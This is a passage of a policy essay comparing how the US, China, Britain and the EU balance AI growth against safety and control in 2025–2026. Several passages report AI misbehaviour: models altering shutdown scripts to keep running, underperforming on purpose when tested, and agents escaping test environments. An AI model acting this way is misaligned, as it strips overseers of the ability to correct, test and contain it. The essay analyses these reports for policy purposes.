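Members of Congress agree more on having a single national law than on what it should say. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, published a draft called the Trump America AI Act. Alston & Bird (2026) found it generally close to the White House framework but different on copyright and AI developers' liability. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Liability could matter a good deal for safety, because a company that may have to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it even if no regulator inspects its work.

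A bipartisan draft followed in early June. According to Pillsbury, it would create a federal system of AI governance and temporarily override certain state laws. If states will later regain their powers, Congress has a reason to make the federal system work.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to reword the provision on state laws. Even so, the power to stop a release through a court order would be stronger than any power in Trump's June order. By early December Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI.

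### The administration's case

In the June order, Trump credited the American lead in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation". On this view, which his officials share, a rule immediately weakens the country's strongest asset, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and its writers understand the technology less well than the companies do. They also argue that if China then took the lead, the United States would have to live with AI built to Chinese standards.

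They add that existing laws already apply to AI. Hacking and fraud are crimes, and in June Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to commit them. In its March framework, the administration preferred existing regulators, such as those for medicine or finance, because they know their industries.

The best argument for the administration's approach is that it could improve defence against cyberattacks. Criminals could use a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software to attack it, but if the hospital gets the model first, it can fix the flaws. In the June order Trump asked officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools. He also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs. Simply delaying good models would leave defenders without them, while attackers could turn to foreign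 ones.

Cooperation may also produce better information than compulsion. Engineers who expect punishment tend to report cautiously and through lawyers, and the NSA can share secret assessments with a company it trusts.

All of this supports giving defenders a head start, which means a developer must temporarily withhold its model from everyone else. A voluntary system achieves that only if every leading developer joins, and the one most worried about falling behind has the strongest reason not to. Rules also differ in how much they burden developers, which the general case against them overlooks. A duty to report serious incidents would take little time from a company that spends billions of dollars on training, and it would give officials the information they now seek by issuing warnings.

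### Did policy change, or only the language?

The government's language about AI has shifted much further than its policy, both toward safety and toward winning. Biden's order had "safe" in its title, while the Action Plan's title was about winning. In the autumn of 2026, Trump went from saying "hoax" to saying "guardrails" in about seven weeks.

Spending on competition and safety is difficult to compare because the government publishes little about it. The Wilson Center's audit lists about $1.9 billion for electricity transmission and $400 million for automated laboratories, but gives no figure for CAISI's testing. Trump attached no new money to the June order and asked officials to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools to detect software flaws. The larger sums are going into growth, which would be true under almost any government because power lines cost more than tests.

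CAISI remains, with a narrower mission, and the NSA gained a leading role in judging frontier models. The government is now better able to detect one kind of danger. Nobody has the power to stop a model's release within the United States, though nobody had it under Biden either.

The United States did reverse course on binding AI safety law in 2025. In January, Trump ended the only federal requirement that frontier developers report their safety tests, and he then put considerable legal effort into removing state rules. The main exception to this reversal was the temporary export control on Anthropic's model. The other important change came in June 2026, when the government began to build a testing system. So far this autumn, it has added mostly statements rather than binding rules. That would change if Michael's reporting system became compulsory, with a penalty for companies that don't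 report.

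## How does China combine AI development with safety and control?

The Chinese government says its AI policy gives equal weight to development and security. President Xi Jinping repeated this at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that running fast means development, running steadily means security, and China cannot neglect either.

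The formula leaves open what officials should do when the two aims conflict, and so does TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a set of guidelines from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. In a single sentence, the committee promised both aims equal weight, called innovation the "first priority" and made preventing risk its starting point and ultimate goal, so an official could cite that sentence to support almost any decision.

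The aims did conflict in 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, was writing rules for generative AI. It first proposed strict controls, then limited them to services open to the public and exempted research and development. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, quoted by Teng (2023) in *Hong Kong Free Press*, thought the change might mean that Beijing believed in "an AI race in which it must remain competitive". The revised rules favoured development on most points but kept the ban on politically forbidden content, which the Party seems to have cared about most.

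### What "security" covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the second half of the formula can refer to almost any danger. The Communist Party made AI a security matter in July 2024, when leaders at its third plenum, a major policy meeting, called for oversight systems to keep AI safe. According to *AI Policy in China*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, official study materials that Xi co-edited classed AI safety as an issue of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity.

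Chen Yixin, who runs China's intelligence and secret police agency as minister of state security, listed six AI-related risks in an article of 13 September 2026. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he put first the threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen wrote that hostile groups could use generative AI to invent political rumours cheaply and in bulk. The other five risks were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, the use of algorithms to govern society, and military AI. He did not list loss of control as a separate risk.

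TC260 published its framework the next day and paid much more attention to engineering. The committee's list of risks includes these:

- Content: a model trained on false or biased material may produce illegal information.
- Data: personal information may leak out of a model's parameters.
- Supply: "individual countries" may use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools.
- Technical safety: a model may deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions.

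Checking a chatbot's political content and checking its safety require different tests. A company can train a chatbot never to criticise the Communist Party without learning whether it would obey a shutdown command. But a regulator that already reviews chatbots for forbidden content could use the same staff and procedures to ask about weapons or autonomy.

### How loss of control entered official documents

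The State Council's 2017 AI plan was mainly about industry. It also called for China to have its first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control AI security risks, though few people outside China noticed these safety goals.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversaw the first AI safety governance framework in September 2024. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework's drafters did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the second version, a year later, they added that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence before doing so. They also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

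By the third version, TC260 treated part of this danger as already present. The committee wrote that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement go beyond what humans can predict and control. It cited reports of models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

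The committee also warned that people can remove an open model's safety features, and that nobody can then repair every copy. This is awkward for China because most of its leading models are open and Xi promotes open source as policy.

In November, Qing Yuan (2026) used stronger language in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. The article warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article may reflect only the journal's view, and it did not call for a slowdown. Five months earlier, another *Qiushi* article, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), had dismissed the idea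 of AI as "digital life" and warned that such confusion could lead to strategic mistakes, so Party writers evidently do not all agree.

The government's plans for development are far more ambitious than its plans for safety. The State Council launched AI+ in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, public services and daily life. Its targets for the adoption of smart devices and AI agents are 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. According to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), economic planners promised to deepen the programme during the five-year plan that began in 2026 to create new sources of growth.

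The five-year plan promises only to "explore" ways of developing AGI, which fits this emphasis on practical use. This cautious wording is weak evidence of concern about safety, because a government that cared more about factories than AGI would have written much the same thing.

### Which documents are binding

| Document | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | No company; it is guidance |
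| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Companies offering AI services to the public |
| Safety governance frameworks, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Nobody |
| AI+ initiative, 2025 | Officials, who have to carry it out |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised October 2025 | Companies in general, but the article on AI mainly gives tasks to the state |
| Five-year plan, 2026 | Officials |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Developers, though as guidelines and not as a statute |

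The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the 2017 plan as non-mandatory, and much of the rest is also advice. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, this is because the CAC did not hurry to make new binding law after the generative AI rules and kept its influence through yearly updates to the framework. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but companies can ignore the framework without breaking the law.

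China's most important binding rule requires a company to pass a government security review and register before it offers an AI service to the public. No US federal law requires this. However, the Chinese rules exempt research and development, so they do not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally. If AI systems begin to build their own successors, they will probably do so first inside laboratories.

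China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article on AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the article commits the state to supporting research, providing data and computing power, and improving ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. The law therefore covers both AI development and safety, but most of the detail is still to come.

The guidelines on AI agents are more specific. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They named "operational loss of control" as a risk and said users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

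These guidelines come closest to what the president has said. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called on governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control", using laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems. China has binding rules for public services and guidance for agents, but it seems to have less for emergencies. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubts that either Beijing or Washington is ready for a real loss-of-control incident, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

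### Why Beijing rejected an American slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", a coordinated slowdown that would need China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) discusses this refusal alongside Chen's article, which appeared the day after Amodei's proposal. Beijing objected to the proposal while its own officials were warning about some of the same dangers. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told *The Guardian* that Amodei and the Chinese government had "more common ground than people might assume".

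Sovereignty was one obstacle. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and will not risk it after spending years catching up with American models. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) argued that each country has the right to choose rules that suit its own conditions, and that nobody should impose a single regulatory template. A pace set by American companies would be particularly hard for China to accept, since China would have had no part in deciding it.

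Export controls made the offer worse for China. Amodei said he wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", and he still supported limits on advanced chip sales. In effect, he was asking China to slow down and stay behind. Some analysts already describe the chip controls as a slowdown that America has forced on China alone.

Chinese officials also suspect that governments use safety as a pretext for denying technology to others. Syzov (2026) reports in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* that Chen warned that countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to impose controls, monopolise standards and build closed ecosystems. When Xi called for human control in his July speech, he also told other governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

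Beijing had good reason to dislike these terms, because Amodei openly stated the aim of preserving a lead. But China has not proposed a slowdown on its own terms either. *Qiushi*'s commentators suggested starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which would not limit frontier models. Beijing most likely does not want a slowdown, because its economic plans depend on spreading AI quickly.

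### Does American race rhetoric weaken Chinese advocates of guardrails?

The direct evidence is limited mainly to a complaint Samm Sacks heard from a Chinese participant in Shanghai about the opening of the American AI plan. The participant was in a position to know, but might also have wanted an American visitor to repeat the complaint back home.

Chinese safety advocates appear to have kept speaking out afterwards. The second safety framework, which added a principle on loss of control, came out less than two months after the American plan. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about superintelligence. One of the two speakers, Zeng Yi, heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. The warnings in *Qiushi* followed in November.

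Rhetoric about a race to AGI could still have made binding limits harder to pass without discouraging anyone from talking about risk. This is difficult to test because China relaxed its draft rules for generative AI in 2023, before American companies emphasized such a race, and because Chinese officials have their own reasons for wanting growth.

Rivalry can also help those who advocate stronger defences against AI risks. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a dangerous advance in hacking ability, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. He urged the government to quickly build a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). He used American progress to argue for stronger defences, much as the White House has used Chinese models to justify testing. This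 argument is less useful to anyone who wants to restrain Chinese developers.

### Does China take frontier risk more seriously than Washington?

In their public statements, Chinese leaders seem to take the risk more seriously than American leaders do. In the week of Trump's "hoax" remark, TC260 described models that hide their abilities from testers. Beijing also has more power to act. It can stop a company from launching an AI service to the public, which nobody in Washington can do.

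It is less clear whether Beijing uses this power to reduce the risks of frontier AI. Wang says regulators turned only this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment, so Chinese oversight had not prevented a model with that ability from reaching users. The incident does not show that China is more careless than the United States, because American models have escaped test environments too.

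China looks weakest on disclosure, since it has no national requirement comparable to California's rules on safety plans and incidents. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis finding that only 3.6% of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 came with a published safety report. Many of the releases were probably minor models that hardly needed one. Even so, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that American leaders will not take Chinese speeches seriously while China's frontier companies have worse safety practices than even Elon Musk's xAI. It suggests that a binding law at least as strong as California's would be more convincing.

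Company practice has since improved. According to Thorbecke, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If companies continue these steps, the 3.6% figure will soon be out of date.

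The opposite reading is that China's safety language mainly serves diplomacy and political control. Xi was speaking to a foreign audience in July, and he used the same speech to welcome a new Chinese-led AI organisation and offer developing countries 5,000 training places. The two official texts also differ slightly. *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (Xi, 2026) says that China gives equal weight to development and security. The English version says only that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which would suit foreign listeners better.

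Diplomacy cannot fully explain China's attention to AI safety, though, because a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would not need AI safety study materials for its own Party members or a long appendix on managing the risks of agents.

The argument about political control is stronger. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, considers China's pursuit of AI inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control, and Chen's list of risks supports this. But the Party can want political control and also sincerely fear losing control of AI. As Thorbecke points out, a Party obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines threaten its power. The two concerns still lead to different priorities. Officials who worry mainly about the Party's survival will fund censorship first, and may neglect a danger that seems distant or mostly threatens people elsewhere.

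The evidence suggests that the Chinese government considers loss of control a real danger but ranks it below political stability and growth. So far it has dealt with this danger mostly through guidance.

A national AI law could change this. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no single national law on AI. In November 2026 officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said they would speed up work on a comprehensive one. According to Thorbecke, the planned legislation will cover the full life cycle of AI, which could include the internal research models that the 2023 rules left out. But the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 also included an AI law, and neither resulted in one.

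## Why has Britain shifted between safety and growth?

Britain, like China, has promised a law on advanced AI but has not yet passed one. Since 2023 its ministers have emphasised safety, then growth, then safety again, but their methods have changed much less. Three prime ministers in a row have funded expertise in testing AI while letting developers decide whether to cooperate.

### Bletchley Park and the safety institute

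In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a "pro-innovation" white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He said he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, so he saw safety partly as a way for the country to compete.

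Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October. In the same speech he said he would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. At the summit at Bletchley Park a week later, governments including those of the United States and China agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

In 2023 it was reasonable to want to understand AI before legislating, but some MPs expected a long delay. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that in August the Commons technology committee urged the government to include a "tightly focused" AI law in that November's King's Speech, which lists the bills planned for the coming session. With an election approaching, the committee thought Parliament would otherwise be unable to pass one until the end of 2025. Sunak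 left the law out of the speech, and Parliament had still not passed one by that date.

According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee complained in early 2024 that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that Britain would otherwise fall behind its competitors and depend on foreign companies for a critical technology.

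### The turn to growth

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment in its first King's Speech. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, confirms that no bill followed (Rough, 2026).

In January 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the investor Matt Clifford for building data centres, expanding public computing power and using AI throughout public services. Starmer had made reviving a weak economy central to his government, and AI was one of the few sources of growth that did not need much public money immediately. The plan kept the safety institute, but a member of a UK parliamentary committee told a minister that people were criticising the plan for "prioritising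 innovation at the cost of effective regulation".

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris against "hand-wringing about safety". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change, but he also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and ruled out work on bias or free speech. Frontier testing continued largely as before, and the institute gave up little of its existing work. The new name suited a government trying to stay on good terms with Washington.

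American politics seems to have affected the bill too. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it to align with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. There was still no bill when peers debated the case for one on 4 June 2026. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, began with scientific innovation, public sector reform and productivity, then presented secure use of AI as a condition for realising those benefits (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

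Parliament did give ministers one relevant power. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that they had not used the power by October.

A weak economy and a new American president explain Britain's turn towards growth better than party politics does, since the party that promised to regulate was the one that put growth first. Both came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

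### Safety returns to the cabinet table

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the model library Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She wrote to Kanishka Narayan, whom the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just made the first AI minister to attend cabinet.

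In a reply to a different committee chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the safety and security of the British people was the "overriding priority" and that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

A few days later, at the Labour Party conference, Narayan said that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Narayan argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Narayan therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

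Lawyers disagreed. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, usually in a civil case, but that is different from a ban on training. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which the picture agency dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. Developers can therefore avoid the supposed ban by training abroad, as nearly all frontier developers already do.

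The government has tried to remove both of Narayan's obstacles. In December 2024 ministers proposed loosening copyright law for AI training, and the 2025 growth plan was meant to bring data centres to Britain. Neither obstacle depends on how dangerous a system is. A company with enough money for licences and electricity could build an uncontrollable system in Britain without breaking copyright law.

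Narayan sounded more willing to legislate in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, calling the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority". Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reports a warning that a major AI cyberattack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable". The article also reports plans to extend two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems.

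Narayan used the factory inspectorate of 1833 to explain why laws are not enough. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until the state appointed inspectors to enforce them. This is a good argument for the AI Security Institute, which employs over a hundred technical experts. But Britain lacks laws on frontier AI, and the institute has no legal right to enter a laboratory, whereas the inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter mills.

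### The institute's warning

The government's tone changed again at the end of November. On the 29th the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a letter about the growing risks of AI, and the next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) gives the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It stressed how unsure it was, but warned that if development continued as it was, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace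 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

A recent attack on the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, probably carried out with the help of AI tools, gave Burnham a more immediate reason for concern. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

Burnham proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. He also created a cabinet committee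 on AI, which he will chair.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the government's domestic measures, including another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The government did not give a separate figure for testing, so the institute's share is unclear.

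It also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Essential services, data centres and IT providers would have to meet tougher standards and report serious attacks within 24 hours, with larger fines for those that failed to comply. These duties would be binding, but most fall on organisations that AI might be used to attack, and few on the companies that develop the AI. The bill does not cover government departments for now, even though one of them had just suffered the attack. Ministers offered an amendment committing them to review whether to include public services.

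So on Burnham's own principles, Britain asks developers for transparency and independent checks, and requires neither.

### Ten gaps in British law

Byrne's committee had already proposed to require both. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials.

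The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report identified ten gaps and recommended action on each.

| Gap | What Britain lacks |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | A statement of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable |
| 2. Access | A legal power to obtain models for testing |
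| 3. Verification | Independent checks on companies' safety claims |
| 4. Internal use | Enforceable controls on training, containment and use inside the laboratory |
| 5. Evidence | Proof of safety before a model's release |
| 6. Incidents | Compulsory reporting |
| 7. Power to stop | A power to restrict or halt deployment |
| 8. Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards when a developer cannot take a model back |
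| 9. Liability | Adequate ways for people to get redress |
| 10. Whistleblowers | Enough protection for staff who reveal dangers |

Several of these powers depend on one another. If the institute could demand a model but nobody could halt its release, a failed test would still have no consequences. A power to halt a release would be arbitrary without an agreed level of unacceptable risk, which is presumably why the committee put definitions first. Tests before release come too late for a model that escapes during development, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The fourth gap concerns that problem, which China's binding rules do not cover.

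The committee acknowledged what the institute had achieved through voluntary cooperation. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May that the institute was one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including Anthropic on Mythos. But the MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to the next model, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

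They did not think one law could do all of this, so they proposed combining targeted rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The general duty resembles British workplace safety law, under which an employer must protect its staff as far as is reasonably practicable and mostly decides how. Such a duty can keep up with changing technology better than a list of required tests. But courts usually work out what the duty means after someone has been hurt, and that process is poorly suited to catastrophic risks.

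The Joint Committee on Human Rights, another group of MPs and peers, reached a similar view out of concern about present harms. Its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), said the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, while also taking important steps on some risks, "especially around national security". The committee called the existing law patchy and said developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

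### Does safety bring growth?

*Guardrails for growth* makes the committee's main economic argument, that better safety rules would speed up growth by restoring trust in AI. Britain has to spread AI through its economy to benefit from it, but people and businesses will not adopt AI that they distrust, and recent incidents have damaged their trust.

The prize, according to the committee, is an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The figure is the top of a wide range. The OECD estimated that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity over the next decade, and the committee applied this to the current size of the economy. It put the top rate at £38 billion a year, which implies a starting point of about £2.9 trillion. The rest is compound growth:

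- At 1.3% a year, output after ten years is 1.013¹⁰ = 1.138 times what it would have been, a gain of 13.8%, or about £400 billion.
- At 0.4% a year, it is 1.004¹⁰ = 1.041 times as large, a gain of 4.1%, or about £120 billion.

A reader who remembers only the larger number will expect more than three times the lower estimate, although the committee wrote "up to". Higher productivity also raises output this much only if people keep working as many hours.

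The £400 billion is an estimate of what AI might add, and nobody has worked out how much of it depends on trust. If distrust were the only thing that could hold Britain at the bottom of the OECD's range, restoring trust would be worth about £280 billion after ten years. But the outcome also depends on how good AI becomes, what it costs and whether workers learn to use it, so the amount a safety law could secure must be much smaller.

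The link between trust and adoption is plausible, and the White House made the same point about American hospitals in 2025. But the committee's own evidence also suggests that AI can spread without trust. The committee expected Chinese open-weight models to spread quickly because they are cheap and easy to get, although they are difficult to control once released. Customers who care most about price may adopt AI without waiting for a regulator to approve it. Those who care about safety will mostly pay for reliability rather than for controls inside a laboratory.

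The argument works better for a disaster that would turn the public against AI in general. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government decided to close all of Germany's nuclear power stations. An AI company has too little reason to prevent that kind of damage, because much of the harm would fall on its competitors, and a law can correct this. But a British law would offer limited protection, because British companies could lose their customers' trust after a disaster caused by an American or Chinese system, even if they had followed every rule.

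The committee's second economic argument, which depends less on public opinion, is that Britain could sell AI assurance (testing and certification) to the rest of the world. A legal duty to have safety claims independently checked would give British assurance firms their first customers. The committee did not estimate the size of this industry, but it would surely be much smaller than £400 billion.

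The ten recommendations may still be right. A power to stop a very dangerous model would be worth having even if it slowed growth slightly. But by presenting safety as a route to growth, the committee gave ministers a reason to drop any safeguard that turned out to slow growth.

### The risk of losing access

On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds made the main case against an AI law on the BBC's Sunday politics programme. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports the central worry, that Britain might take a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Reynolds thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counterproductive, and that no single country could pass such a law alone. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as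 saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

Reynolds saw the contest over AI as largely between the United States and China, and said that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. This framing is competitive, but Britain does not expect to win the contest and fears being left out of it.

Officials have a narrower fear that a new regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American models, as *The Guardian* reported and Constantin relays. That access helps Britain prepare its defences. The institute recently found, for example, that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. If the companies stopped cooperating, the government would know less about the danger. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with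 the two leading countries, and describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament regularly does this for foreign cars and medicines, whose makers accept British rules because they want British customers. Whether AI companies would do the same depends on how large the British market is for them and how much complying would cost. These companies still sell frontier models in the European Union, which has a binding law and a much larger market, though they have released some products there later than elsewhere.

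Reynolds and Byrne are partly talking about different risks. A law on sales could protect British users from a faulty product and help officials respond to incidents. It could do much less about a system that escapes from a laboratory in California, and the committee noted that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most leading models. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is a partial exception. But strict rules on work inside laboratories would fall mainly on DeepMind, the one frontier developer with a large British base, and its American owner could move that work abroad.

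The committee's ten proposals also differ greatly in how much they threaten access. Protecting whistleblowers employed in Britain would give companies little reason to withhold their models. Compulsory incident reports probably would not either, since California already requires them from large developers. A power to block releases is riskier, because a company that feared a long delay might launch in Britain last. Reynolds's argument is a serious objection to Britain acting alone on compulsory testing and the power to block releases, but it is weak against the other proposals.

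### Expertise without a frontier industry

Britain's testing expertise has influenced its government. Burnham told MPs that his intervention had come partly from the institute, and a prime minister without such a body would probably not have spoken about self-improving AI in such detail. The expertise also gives companies and other governments a reason to talk to British officials, whom they could otherwise ignore.

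Voluntary access has not given ministers control over what developers do, and it has made them more cautious about seeking any. In 2023 Sunak set up the institute so that the government could understand AI before writing laws about it. By December 2026, officials were worried that a law would stop the institute from understanding AI. If both arguments hold, there is never a good time to legislate, because the more useful voluntary access becomes, the more the government would lose by replacing it.

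One solution might be for Parliament to give the government a reserve power to test models offered in Britain, which ministers could use only if a developer refused voluntary access or hid a serious incident. Companies that cooperate would notice little change, and those thinking of stopping would have a reason to continue. Some might still object to the power itself, but Britain would find out how much its access depends on having no law, which ministers can now only guess.

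## What do the European Union and smaller AI powers put first?

The European Union has the kind of AI law that British ministers are afraid to pass. Since 2024 its leaders have put competitiveness first in most of their AI policy, and in 2026 they delayed large parts of the AI Act but left the duties for the most capable models almost unchanged. Australia, India and Canada have relied mainly on existing law and voluntary testing, while South Korea has passed a general AI law with very small fines.

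### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly regulates AI by its use. It bans a few practices and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run an electricity network. A separate chapter requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the market to keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

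Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and the European Commission can add others that it considers equally powerful. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists the extra duties. The company must:

- evaluate the model
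- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack

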